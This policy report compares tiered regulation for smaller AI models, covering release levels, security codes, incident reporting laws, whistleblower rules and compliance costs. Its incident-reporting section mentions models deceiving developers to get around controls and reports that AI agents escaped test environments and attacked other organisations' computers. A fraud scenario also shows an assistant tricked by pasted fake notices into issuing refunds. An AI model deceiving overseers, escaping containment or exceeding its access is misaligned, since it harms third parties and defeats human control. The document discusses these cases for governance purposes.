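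The first argument against the new duties is that they could hinder research. Universities often lack staff to handle legal requirements, though a compute floor could exempt many of them. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the lowest floor above. But academics also study models that companies release, and they would lose access to any that a company kept closed because of the duties.

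The other main objection is that the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models might ignore another country's rules, leaving domestic developers with costs their rivals don't have. Anderljung and colleagues suggest discouraging companies from moving abroad by applying rules to every model that people in a country can use, but this works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download from elsewhere. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make developing safer open models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China.

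The Manhattan Institute notes that many companies can host the same open model, and that competition among them pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that restrictions on open models would let the government favour one way of developing AI over another.

These are strong arguments against bans and licences, but weaker against a short test and a published result. There is some agreement on testing the most capable models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. The Manhattan Institute's plan for regular open releases also depends on independent evaluations.

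### A security baseline for all AI systems

Some security measures make sense regardless of a model's risk level. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles, from staff training to the safe disposal of old models. It covers AI systems of any capability, except those that academics build only for research and don't intend to deploy. The government wrote it as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published the resulting specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

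The Code assigns duties by role. Anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer, and anyone who puts it to use in their own infrastructure is a system operator. The medical company is a developer because it fine-tunes Model A, and also an operator if it runs the note-taker for clinics. Under the Code, it would have to:

- give the note-taker only the permissions it needs in other systems, such as patient records
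- rerun tests on Model A instead of relying on the original developer's results
- publish a way for outsiders to report security flaws
- prepare and test plans for handling an incident and restoring the system
- record what the system and its users do
- tell clinics before it changes the model

Most of these measures are ordinary software security, with a few additions for AI. How much protection a system needs depends on what it is connected to and how sensitive its data are, so a weak model with access to patient records may need more than a stronger model without that access. Under the Code, developers should also limit how fast outsiders can query a model, which makes the model harder to copy.

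It requires the developer to use only "proportionate protections" for a model's parameters where these could be confidential. Keeping them from a foreign intelligence service is much harder and needs costly measures of the kind that frontier companies plan. Protecting Model A to that level would have little point, because a government could match the model for about $1.2 million.

Users of an open-weight model also need to know that they have the genuine files, because someone could publish an altered copy under the same name with hidden harmful behaviour. The Code therefore requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The medical company can calculate the hash of its own copy of Model A and compare it with the published one at almost no cost.

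Secrecy matters more before a release decision than after it. If someone steals Model B during testing and posts the files online, the model becomes public before its developer has decided whether to release it. Until the tests are finished, the developer should encrypt the files, let only a few employees copy them and record each access. If the model turns out to need third-level safeguards, the developer has to keep these protections permanently.

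### Releasing Model A and Model B

The decision on Model A depends on further cybersecurity tests. If it only memorised published solutions and has no other unusual abilities, its developer can reasonably place it in the first level and publish the parameters. If the ability is real but the security specialist finds nothing that comparable free models can't do, the second level is safer. The developer could run Model A on its own servers for a few months, watch how customers use it, and then publish the parameters. If the specialist finds a dangerous ability that those models lack, Model A belongs in the third level and should stay on the developer's servers.

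The developer should not release Model B as an open-weight model in its current form. The model's refusals are weak, and the developer doesn't yet know which of the teacher's dangerous abilities the model has. If tests show that it has one, the developer can either offer it only as a hosted service with filters and customer checks, or retrain it without the relevant text.

Retraining would cost about $900,000, since the developer can reuse the rest of the teacher's text. Filtering the 3 trillion tokens before the first training run would have cost between about $2,000 and $47,000, depending on how efficiently the developer did it. Some evidence suggests that filtering would work for a distilled model. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which distillation on filtered data robustly suppressed unwanted abilities, though the student models had at most 500 million parameters, a sixtieth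 of Model B's size.

Whether to retrain Model B or offer it as a hosted service depends partly on which dangerous ability it has. If it has learned dangerous biology, retraining could remove most of that knowledge and leave a useful general model. If it is good at attacking computer systems, removing that knowledge might also make it worse at writing and repairing code, so a hosted service is probably better. Even a retrained Model B would start in the second level, because someone with the right data could teach it the missing biology again.

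## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Some of the evidence behind a developer's release decision will turn out to be wrong or go out of date. In the expert survey that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 97% of respondents thought leading laboratories should keep testing their models for dangerous capabilities after release.

### The monitoring steps for three kinds of company

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the developer do a light reassessment every three months and before large updates, collect incident reports, and change the safeguards if the model moves to a different risk level. The developer should also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model quickly.

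How much of this a company can do depends on whether it can see how people use the model and whether it controls the copies they use:

| Step | Company that hosts its own model | Company that builds on someone else's model | Publisher of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess every three months | Rerun the tests with new prompting methods and tools | Test the finished product and check for newly found flaws in the base model | Test the published files with new fine-tuning methods |
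| Reassess before large updates | Test the new version before customers get it | Also retest when the supplier changes the base model | Test each new version before publishing it |
| Collect incident reports | Usage records, complaints and a contact address | The same for the product, and tell the supplier about faults in the model | A contact address, and searches of code-sharing sites and social media |
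| Respond to a higher risk level | Tighten filters, permissions or customer checks | Remove tools or permissions, or switch to another base model | Warn users and change the next version |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off or return to an earlier version | Switch off the product | Stop distributing it, although existing copies remain |

The regular tests cost a hosting company little. Running the $3 automated test described earlier four times a year would cost Model A's developer $12 in computing. Two days of staff time per run, at $1,000 a day, would add $8,000 a year.

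Rare misuse is hard to find by reading usage records at random. If one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse and an employee reads 500 random conversations a month, the monthly chance of seeing even one case is about 0.5%. Searching for warning signs, such as an account that sends nearly the same request hundreds of times, usually works better.

Anderljung and colleagues admit that "large updates" needs a more precise definition. A small developer could define a large update as any change to the model's parameters, its safeguards or the tools it can use.

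A company that builds on a hosted model may not know when its supplier makes such a change. It can ask for a contract that gives it advance notice or the right to stay on a fixed version. The medical company avoids this problem by running its own copy of Model A, but it has to find out about new flaws and install corrected versions itself.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can also cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues advise against uses in which switching off the model would be dangerous, unless there are robust measures to prevent that. Clinics that rely on the note-taker therefore need another way to write notes during an outage.

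The publisher of an open-weight model can't see private use, but it can still monitor the model in ways that don't depend on usage records. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the methods in the EU's Code for systemic-risk models include rewards for people who report flaws, support for outside research, and monitoring of code repositories and social media. Smaller companies under the Code can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring.

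### Who must report incidents, and how fast

Four sets of rules require companies to tell a public authority about serious AI incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier developers | 72 hours, and 24 hours if there is such a risk | January 1, 2027 |
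| EU, systemic-risk models | Providers of these models | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for the most serious disruption | December 2027 or August 2028 |

California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, the 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. In New York, that report doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state's new AI office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

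Both states use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of the model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways
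- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Fraud that costs victims $10 million therefore does not have to be reported, even if the fraudsters used a frontier model. The EU's broader rules cover a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, a provider has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

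The EU's reporting duty for high-risk uses depends on what a system does, so it can apply to a product built on a small model. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty should take effect on the same dates, because it applies only to systems those rules class as high-risk.

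California may soon require companies to report more incidents, and to report them faster. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. The attacks prompted calls for a lower reporting threshold, and Governor Newsom asked experts for recommendations. In November 2026, the experts proposed cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Neither proposal is law yet, and the legislature returns on December 7. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until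 January 2028.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that no US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

### Incidents that no rule covers

Under the state laws, whether a developer must report an incident depends more on the model's training compute than on the harm. Suppose someone uses Model B to help make a pathogen that kills 60 people. Model B is below the state threshold, so its developer would not have to tell California or New York. The EU would require a report only if Model B counted as a systemic-risk model. Health authorities and the police would investigate the deaths, but they might not learn for a long time that the model was involved.

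Under California's law, according to the text in AGORA, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving their non-frontier foundation models. This includes small models made by OpenAI or Google. Model A's developer has never trained a frontier model, so the law neither requires nor encourages it to report.

Several other serious incidents would also go unreported under these rules:

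- A scammer uses a small open-weight model to impersonate hundreds of people's relatives.
- An agent built on a small model breaks into another company's server and deletes its files.
- A medical note-taker that EU law doesn't class as high-risk writes down the wrong dose, and a patient dies.
- A specialist DNA model helps someone design a more harmful virus.
- A government scoring system wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud. CalMatters (2025) lists such systems among those that California's frontier law leaves out.

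Other laws may cover part of an incident. EU data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, whatever software was involved. Medical device rules might apply to some versions of the note-taker. But an official who receives one of these reports may not ask which AI model the company used, and so may not notice that several incidents share a cause.

California's November proposals would leave most of these gaps open because they cover only catastrophic risk, not harms such as automated discrimination or threats to children's mental health. The experts argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test models for other harms. Such testing would help find problems before release, but it wouldn't reveal incidents afterwards.

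### A fraud involving Model A

Suppose the developer of Model A has published the model's parameters. A software company uses them to build a customer-service assistant and sells it to forty online shops. The assistant can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval.

A group of fraudsters discovers that the assistant treats whatever customers paste into the chat as true. They order goods, receive them, and paste in a fake courier notice saying the parcel was lost. In three weeks, the assistant pays out 1,500 fraudulent refunds averaging $120, or $180,000 in total.

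An accountant at one shop notices the problem first, because refunds have tripled. The shop tells the software company, which searches its records and finds the same fake notice in conversations at 11 other shops. The software company runs its own copy of Model A, so the model's developer won't find out unless someone tells it.

No AI law requires anyone to report the fraud. Under the California and New York laws, Model A is below the compute threshold and the loss is far below $1 billion. The software company only builds on another company's model, so it isn't a frontier developer. Under EU law, Model A is not a systemic-risk model, and ordinary customer service is not a high-risk use. If the fraudsters also obtained other customers' addresses, the shops might have to report a data breach.

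The companies could still report the refund fraud voluntarily, but California's official channel is for critical safety incidents, and the fraud doesn't meet that definition. Frontier developers and the public can report those incidents confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The shops can go to the police, and anyone can submit the case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events.

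The software company can do the most to stop the fraud. It can switch off automatic refunds at all 40 shops within minutes, or require an employee to approve each one. It could also block the wording of the fake notice, but the fraudsters would soon change it. For a lasting fix, the company can make the assistant check the courier's records before it issues a refund. It should then test the new version with other kinds of false document, since the same weakness may affect discounts or changes of address.

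Model A's developer can train the next version to treat pasted text more cautiously and warn other companies that use the current version. If it hosted the model, it could also search its records of other customers for the same trick and update the model for all of them. The fraud doesn't change Model A's place in the four-level release scheme, which covers only severe risks to public safety. A developer that monitored only for those risks would have no reason to act on the fraud.

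The most useful report in this case is therefore the software company's report to Model A's developer, which these laws don't require. The developer could ask for such reports in its licence and give an address for them. It couldn't easily enforce that term, but a company that wants the next version of Model A to be better has some reason to comply.

### How much a lower tier should report

Lighter rules for non-frontier systems could require companies to report every incident or only severe ones, or could leave reporting voluntary.

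Requiring every fault to be reported would produce far more reports than a small office could read. The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and a separate OECD monitor counted 435 in a single month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A legal duty to report would add many incidents that never become public. If 5,000 AI products each had one reportable fault a week, an office would receive 260,000 reports a year. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 27 full-time staff and leave them no time to investigate. A serious report, like the one about Model B and the pathogen, could wait for weeks among complaints about minor errors such as wrong opening hours.

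If only severe incidents were reportable and one product in 100 had one each year, the same office would receive 50 reports. It could spend a week on each with little more than one member of staff. But it would probably not learn of the refund fraud, and it would not learn of near misses, which can reveal a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

Voluntary reporting is the least burdensome option, but companies have reasons not to disclose their failures. Even large companies make limited commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. The company said only that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

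Two earlier proposals combine these approaches. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote for the governor in 2025, recommended compulsory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. The government would run the system, much as it does in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting to an independent body.

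A year after passing its frontier AI law, California is still working out how to triage incident reports, or decide which need attention first. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list triage among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also say that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. On triage, the law so far mainly shows that a reporting duty alone isn't enough. Triage would be harder in a lower tier, which would cover thousands of companies instead of a few dozen at most.

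For non-frontier systems, it is probably best to make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and to offer a short voluntary form for the rest. "Severe" could mean a death, a serious injury, a large financial loss or a successful attack on another organisation's systems, whatever the size of the model. The company that runs the product should be responsible for reporting, because it usually learns of an incident first.

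The form should ask for the name and version of the base model. California's law requires only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. That may be enough when a developer reports on its own well-known model, but when hundreds of products share Model A, the office needs the model's name to see that 12 small frauds come from one weakness. Software could group the voluntary reports by model and alert staff when a group grows quickly, so staff wouldn't have to read each report on arrival.

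Small companies may also need more time to write a full report. They could send a few lines within 72 hours and add the details later. California and New York already let frontier developers amend their first report.

California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which may make companies more candid. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised totals once a year. An annual summary comes much too late for a shop that is losing money to a new fraud. An office for smaller systems should send quick warnings that describe the flaw and the affected model without naming the company that reported it.

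### Protecting employees who report risks

An employee may know about a danger that the company has decided not to report. Protecting that person costs about the same whether the company trains a frontier model or a small one, because it doesn't require a specialist team or a large computing budget. The company needs a written promise not to retaliate, contracts that don't forbid employees from reporting dangers, and someone to receive the reports.

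California's frontier law gives strong protection to a small group of people. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation.

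The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The experts' November proposals would extend the protection to contractors and former employees.

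The law's coverage depends more on the company than on the model. Its whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, even one below the compute threshold, so a safety researcher at a frontier company can report a danger from one of its small models and be protected. A researcher who finds the same danger in Model B is not protected unless Model B's developer has also trained a frontier model. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous small model may not be illegal.

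CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the frontier rules it compares protect whistleblowers, but New York's RAISE Act does not. In the EU, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice protects whistleblowers at companies that have signed it, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains, but the chapter covers only systemic-risk models. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act at a company of any size. An employee of Model A's developer could rely on it when reporting false technical documentation, but perhaps not when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

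A legislature could close most of this gap by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger from an AI system in good faith, regardless of the developer's size or training compute. A small company can also promise this protection without waiting for a law. An anonymous channel may not work in a company of 15 people, where colleagues can guess who complained. Such a company should therefore name someone outside it to receive reports, such as a lawyer or an independent board member, and tell employees in writing that they may also go directly to a public authority.

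## Costs and benefits of separate, lighter standards

A small developer can adopt most of the light practices described so far for a few thousand dollars each. Legislators have a harder decision, because a duty meant for risky models also takes time and money from the developers of harmless ones. Legislators could leave all non-frontier systems to ordinary law, hold every model to the same standard, or write tiered rules with lighter requirements for weaker systems.

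### Three designs compared

The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply almost only to frontier models. The EU has tiered rules, with documentation duties for general-purpose models and safety duties for those with systemic risk. No large jurisdiction seems to apply a single safety standard to every model, although the UK's voluntary code comes close for cybersecurity.

| | Frontier rules only | One standard for all | Graded tiers |
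|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Misses distilled, specialist and unusually efficient models | Every model on paper, but no single level suits them all | Most models, if the tiers follow risk as well as size |
| Cost to developers | High for a few large companies, nothing for the rest | Heaviest for small companies, relative to their size | Low for most, high for a few |
| Ease of enforcement | A few companies to supervise | Thousands of companies to supervise | A few to supervise closely and many to spot-check, with more boundaries to argue over |
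| Resistance to evasion | Weak, since a model just below the line has no duties | No line to stay under, but little chance of inspection | Better, since a model below the upper line still has basic duties |

A single standard would be too heavy for some developers or too weak for others. Model A's developer could probably afford a full assessment under the EU Code, but the cost would be far out of proportion for the medical company. A standard light enough for the medical company to afford would offer little protection against a model that can break into networks unaided.

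Adding a much less expensive lower tier only slightly reduces the incentive to evade frontier duties. If the frontier duties cost $300,000 a year and the lower tier costs $10,000, a developer that evades the frontier duties saves $290,000, compared with $300,000 if there were no lower tier. The main benefit of the lower tier is that this developer still has to test its model and report severe incidents.

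Tiers also help regulators adapt as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, estimated that training a model with the capabilities typical of the compute threshold cost over $150 million at the time and would cost $1 million by 2028. A regulator with a single threshold would need to raise it to keep its workload manageable but lower it to cover every dangerous model. With two thresholds, it can raise the upper one as the best models improve and lower the other as training becomes more efficient.

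*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) more cautiously suggests that a threshold below the frontier could become justified if society doesn't adapt quickly enough to more capable models. It put models just below the 2024 frontier at 10^24 to 10^25 operations, a range that includes Kimi K2.5.

### The case for keeping frontier rules narrow

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, in August 2026, Maldonado argued that an overly broad frontier definition is a "compliance tax" because developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk would have to write risk frameworks, pay for audits and file reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that governments have little technical expertise, so work on harmless models takes officials away from dangerous ones.

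Maldonado would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI, such as the rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, the harm is the same whether the model is large or small, so a compute threshold is irrelevant.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises California for requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of fixed technical measures. Experts don't yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour, and the reports should help legislators write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. However, legislators will learn little about non-frontier models from a law that covers only frontier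 ones.

Small systems may also need less regulation because they are easier to control. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) argues that smaller systems with a well-defined purpose are often easier to interpret and govern, but accepts that an efficient system can still be unjust.

Customers might make developers careful even without rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to competing businesses. Unsafe AI costs these businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer version, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the businesses generally increases that investment.

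This incentive works for harms that customers pay for, such as the refund fraud involving Model A, but is much weaker for harm to third parties. The main model also includes only one provider and no open-weight systems, whereas many non-frontier systems are open-weight.

These are good reasons not to apply frontier rules to Model A, but they don't rule out a lower tier with its own name, staff and short list of duties. The frontier category could then stay as narrow as Maldonado wants. The strongest concern about a lower tier is its effect on small firms. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* point out that limiting innovation is a bigger worry in fields like healthcare, where many start-ups are trying to use AI, than in frontier development, where a few large companies have stable funding.

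### Whether laws on uses would catch severe harm

Governor Newsom raised the opposite concern when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires far less of developers but uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so his objection also applies to it.

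Later evidence, such as Puri's study of online harm from small models and Kimi K2.5 outperforming GPT-4 with less training compute, partly supports him. Sexton adds that rules on models don't cover agent products such as OpenClaw, which can control a computer and pose different risks from the models inside them.

Laws on how AI is used would handle some of these cases well. If an employer uses Model A to screen job applicants and it unfairly rejects women, discrimination law applies regardless of the model's size. The refund fraud was already a crime, and the companies involved had the motive and the means to stop it.

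These laws would do much less to prevent someone from making a pathogen with Model B's help. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but prosecution after an attack comes too late, and prison may not deter someone planning mass murder. Rules on automated decisions don't apply, because nobody is deciding on a loan or a job. If the person runs a downloaded copy at home, no business is deploying the model, so none has a duty to assess the use beforehand. The victims' families might sue the developer, but a small company could not pay for harm on that scale. The best chance to prevent the harm is for the developer to test the model before publishing it, which laws on uses don't require.

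If an AI agent breaks into another company's server, the business running it may not have intended an attack, and computer-crime laws generally require intent. The business might still have to pay damages, which gives it some reason to limit what the agent can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws are unsuited to dangers that arise during training, such as a tendency to deceive. Users can rarely detect these dangers and may be the victims. The argument is about frontier systems, but it also applies to any dangerous ability that a developer can find more easily than a user.

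Laws that regulate how AI is used can also cost more than laws that regulate models, because many more companies use AI than develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and most business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on people's access to jobs, credit and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

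### What compliance costs

Most published cost figures are forecasts. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) compared official US estimates with the answers of three chatbots asked to act as compliance officers. Rinehart used a similar method for New York's original RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), and for AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions, in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeat earlier studies' figures for the EU.

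| Rule | Estimated cost per company or system | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for frontier developers | 333 hours a year | Official total of 5,000 hours, divided among 15 companies | Reported March 2025 |
| California's privacy risk assessments | 120 hours ($6,768) in the first year, then 18–36 hours a year | Economists' talks with industry | Reported March 2025 |
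| California's rules on automated decisions | 240–360 hours ($21,874–$32,810) in the first year, then 36–108 hours a year | Economists' own judgement | Reported March 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, before its amendment | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 hours a year | Chatbots | June 2025 |
| California's AB 1018 | $2 million–$6 million over ten years | Four language models | September 2025 |
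| EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of a system's total cost | Earlier studies | 2024 and 2021 |

None of these figures measures what companies spent, and official estimates have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 US government estimates, of which 76 gave no dollar cost and one was too low by as much as $270 million. Trade groups said the Commerce Department's 5,000-hour estimate was far too low.

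The chatbots' estimates are no more reliable. For the Commerce Department's rule, they ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart reads the results as a sign that official estimates are too low, but chatbot estimates that aren't based on observed compliance can't establish that. Rinehart expected the original RAISE Act to require roughly one full-time employee in its first year, whereas thezvi, in *RTFB*, thought that the Act's drafters had deliberately tried to avoid substantial costs. The 17% figure for the EU is an estimate for a draft of the AI Act, made in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law.

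Some compliance costs, such as those of reading the law, writing a risk plan, training staff and keeping records, are about the same even for a small model. Others, such as the cost of investigating users' complaints, grow with the model's size or use.

A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm because the firm has less revenue to pay it from:

share of revenue = fixed cost ÷ annual revenue

A law that required 1,070 hours of work in its first year, the lowest estimate for the original RAISE Act, would cost a company about $60,000 at the average wage of $56.40 an hour that California's economists used. That is 3% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million, which is 250 times the share for a company that earns $500 million (0.012%).

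The real difference could be larger because a start-up may have to hire consultants. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart gives for cybersecurity consultants, the work would cost about $158,000, or 8% of the start-up's revenue.

### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

The EU's Code of Practice makes some allowances for smaller companies. These are firms with fewer than 250 employees and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750, if their revenue or assets are also below certain limits. According to the European Commission's text, a smaller company that signs the safety chapter can:

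- give less detail in its report on each model, as far as its size and capacity require
- put one board member in charge of overseeing risk, instead of a committee
- have its board review the risk process from time to time, instead of relying on an internal audit team

The Code requires larger signatories to have a senior manager who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or product development. Smaller companies must also have a senior manager who monitors risk, but the Code doesn't say whether that manager can have those other responsibilities. It does say that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting.

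The relief reduces paperwork and organisational requirements but leaves the main safety work in place. If Model B counts as a systemic-risk model, its developer still has to assess all four mandatory risks and leave a safety margin, even with only 15 employees. Few small companies need this relief, since 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $17 million at the chip prices used earlier. It doesn't help Model A's developer because the safety chapter doesn't apply to Model A.

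California's revenue threshold exempts smaller frontier developers from more of the substantive requirements, including the safety framework. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, legislators introduced a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that revenue is better than compute or training cost for identifying which companies can bear heavier rules. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would benefit from revenue-based thresholds.

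*More on SB 53* objects that a developer's revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer just because a start-up built it. The post argues that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of any size, but the objection about revenue is sound even if one takes the risks seriously. It is especially strong for open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away may have millions of users and almost no revenue.

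The EU's approach handles this objection better. A company's small size is a good reason to shorten its reports or help it pay for tests, but the dangers it must test for should depend on the model.

### Side effects of tiers

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will keep their models under 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay below the revenue limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that developers could use techniques such as fine-tuning to make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* says that high compliance costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to comply technically with the EU's law while avoiding as much of it as they can.

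These sources offer arguments but no documented cases of AI developers shrinking a model to avoid a rule. There is evidence of similar behaviour in France, which *More on SB 53* mentions. Extra obligations begin there at 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. AI developers could be shrinking models undetected. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

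Compliance costs alone give frontier developers little reason to build weaker models. Even at the highest estimate of 2,810 hours, complying with the original RAISE Act would cost about $283,000 at the lawyers' wage in California's study, less than 0.3% of a $100 million training run. A developer would lose more by selling a weaker model, though it might still do so to avoid fines or publicity.

A developer's motives would also be hard to prove. Model B's developer could get below the EU's threshold by discarding a third of its large teacher's text instead of half. That would save about $160,000 in specialist testing and about $5 million in computing, and an inspector couldn't tell which saving motivated the developer.

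Another worry is that rules will spread to more models. *More on SB 53* predicts that California will eventually regulate large companies that customise other developers' models, and that the exemption for small developers will shrink. However, some recent changes went the other way. California narrowed its bill before passing it, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models.

There is better evidence that a fixed threshold will cover more models over time, even if the law doesn't change. Besides Epoch AI's projections, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 public models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148.

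Large companies may also gain from rules that they can afford and their rivals can't. The calculation above shows that fixed costs favour large companies, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety rules have increased their market share. Several trade associations with large technology companies as members opposed SB 53 or demanded changes, which suggests that some large companies don't expect an advantage, though Anthropic supported the bill. These positions are weak evidence about lower tiers, because SB 53 exempts most small rivals.

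Frontier-only rules can protect large companies in a different way. *More on SB 53* argues that suddenly increasing duties at a revenue threshold discourages growing companies from challenging the leaders. It notes that about 9,100 US companies, including banks and retailers, have sales above $500 million. The heavier duties might discourage some of them from training their own frontier model, though most would license one anyway because training is expensive.

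Finally, customers may treat a lower tier as a certificate of safety. There is no direct evidence of this from AI tiers, but it is plausible because even a careful reader can mistake a shallow review for a thorough one. The EU's Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. The rules for a lower tier could go further and forbid companies from advertising their models as government-approved.

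Reports can also become a formality. Reason Foundation criticises California for requiring large developers to send summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, even if nothing has changed. The law does let developers propose another reasonable schedule. A lower tier could avoid most unnecessary reports by requiring a new one only after a change to the model, its safeguards or its tools.

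### Remedies for the side effects

Legislators can keep thresholds current by revising them on a schedule. Reason Foundation writes that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/16)

Here C₀ is the compute needed at the start. After four years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold by about 40% a year. This formula suits the lower tier, while the frontier threshold should follow the best models.

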